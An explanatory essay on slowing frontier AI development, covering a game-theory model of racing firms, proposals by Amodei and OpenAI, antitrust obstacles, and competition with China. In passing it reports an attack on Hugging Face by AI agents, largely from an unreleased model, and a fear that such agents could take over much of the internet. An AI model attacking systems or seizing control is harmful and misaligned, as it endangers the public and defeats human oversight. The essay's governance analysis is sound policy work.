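In their model, safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a certain level of capability, and this safe level rises at a steady rate. A firm can develop faster than that, at the same rate, or not at all. If the more advanced firm goes above the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

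Suppose two firms racing side by side each increase their profits by 10% a year, and the safe level rises at half their top speed. If they keep to the safe level, their profits grow by only 5% a year. The firms, deciding together, would accept the slower growth if racing brought a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year.

But each firm decides for itself, so it also has to consider what its rival will do. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the two firms stay level with each other and with safety. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the first firm gets a temporary lead and a higher risk of disaster.

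Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by holding back even if its rival races. In between, either racing or holding back can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement without penalties might help in this middle range by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint. Faster safety progress and more patience about future profits make holding back easier to sustain, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

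Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. With a three-month delay, a firm that breaks away can now make three months of progress before its rival can react. Longer delays make breaking away more tempting. Embedded evaluators might shorten the delay, but only if rivals or a regulator learn what they find.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, teams were more careful when they did not know anyone's capability, including their own, but they chose once and could not react. Information about a rival seems more useful when a developer gets it in time to change its plans.

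Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the danger of hidden models, because they assume these models are harmless until deployment. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model. Their result also covers only two firms, and five firms may find it harder to watch one another and respond.

### The proposals

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter envisaged an international effort. It was easier to sign than a request for a particular limit would have been, but it left the limit and its enforcement to be decided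 later.

Amodei had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

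- Each developer takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

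The first step contains no speed limit, but the other two would be hard to enforce without some such way of seeing inside companies.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Developers would have to assess the risks of training, internal deployment and release.

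The law would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to build better AI. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a developer produces a new model every four months and relies on each one to build the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

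Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of this wait. It also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the postponement, which makes it better evidence of voluntary caution than a pause after a break-in would be. But Anthropic chose the length itself and can return to its earlier pace at any time.

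Mowshowitz supports requiring independent audits of risk reports but suspects the law would be easy to evade, because a company could write a report that satisfied the rules without taking the exercise seriously. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate policy for its own decisions. Under Amodei's outline, states could still pass stronger laws and developers that complied could still be sued, so a weak federal test wouldn't be the only safeguard.

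Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

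Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

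A developer can calculate perplexity during training, before anyone has built a product. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model much better at hacking without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI would use other evaluations too, but has not said how much each would count. It has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

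Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit. The proposal lacks most of what a rule would need.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who verifies it | What happens to a developer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Left open, with a request for US government help | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's three steps | Developers in democratic countries, with government support, and later governments together | Embedded evaluators within companies. Checking other countries is an unsolved problem | The outline sets no penalty |
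| Amodei's outline for a law | Legislators and regulators | Government agencies or authorised testers, and embedded evaluators | A regulator could block training or deployment |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Apparently developers, through common standards, though OpenAI says society must decide the ultimate limit | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

Amodei's proposed law comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model, because it would bind every developer it covered and include a way to stop any that didn't comply. OpenAI's thresholds could become equally binding if a government adopted them. Business Today reported that OpenAI had called in September for international standards to solve collective action problems, so its voluntary proposal doesn't mean it opposes regulation.

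### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. If three car makers agreed to sell fewer cars, prices would probably rise and customers could sue. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development in much the same way under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

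*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares several ways developers could cooperate. They could test each other's models, report accidents to one another, share computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a test reached a dangerous threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A joint pause carries more legal risk because it directly limits what customers can buy. Sharing information can also create legal risk if it includes release dates or other commercial plans.

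Felstead argues that the fear of a lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation even where a court would allow it. He proposes clearer official guidance and legal safe harbours, which protect specified kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to joint research and setting standards. Under the Act, courts weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harm to competition instead of automatically ruling it illegal. But the Act is meant to encourage joint research, so an agreement to do less research fits it poorly. Holland & Knight calls the existing protection partial.

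An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case. It quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This promise openly ties the developer's restraint to that of its competitors, which makes it useful for safety but also suspicious to an antitrust lawyer.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption for safety talks could also give companies a chance to discuss prices, customers or which products to delay. Lawmakers could write a narrow exemption and have officials attend the meetings. They could also set the limit themselves, so that developers would be following a law instead of making a deal with each other. The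 legal risk is therefore a stronger argument against the agreement in OpenAI's proposal than against the regulation in Amodei's.

### Whether a limit would protect the leading companies

Antitrust law also reflects a worry that leading companies will use rules to keep competitors out. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only large, established developers could afford Amodei's proposed regulation. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%.

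The magazine also questions METR's independence, alleging that it gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This wouldn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but a law that relied on embedded evaluators would need a way of selecting them that rival developers also trusted.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. He objects to giving Amodei so much say over the solution while Anthropic leads the race and prepares to sell shares to the public. His objection is a much stronger argument for having legislators set the rule than for having no rule.

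A limit's design determines whether it helps the leaders. A rule requiring every developer to move at half speed would tend to keep them in their current order. A limit on capability would stop the leaders first and let newcomers catch up. Lawmakers could also exempt small models, as California and New York do, so a start-up would face the full requirements only once it approached the frontier. The exemption wouldn't help a well-funded newcomer that wanted to overtake Anthropic, but the newcomer's models could be just as dangerous as Anthropic's.

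In Gan's results, the common rule limiting speed helps far more than removing a competitor. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two developers race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Established companies could cite these figures as a reason to keep newcomers out, but the common rule lowers the chance to about 6% with either two or three developers.

### China and the Trump administration

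A rule that binds only American developers doesn't cover all competitors. Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American developers halve their speed and Chinese developers don't slow down, the lead lasts another 16 months. It would last longer if Chinese developers made some of their progress by copying American models, because they would have less to copy.

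Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls on chips, which are meant to slow Chinese developers without requiring an agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and may be larger than Amodei believes. He has also asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from competition with China and how much from the benefits he expects from AI.

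Getting China to agree would be hard. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Export controls give American developers more time, but they also make this accusation more believable to Chinese officials. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't show either side how fast the other was developing its next model.

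President Trump also rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Amodei's proposed law would need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Developers could agree on OpenAI's thresholds without a new law. But without government support, they would bear more of the antitrust risk, and nobody could force a company that stayed out to comply.
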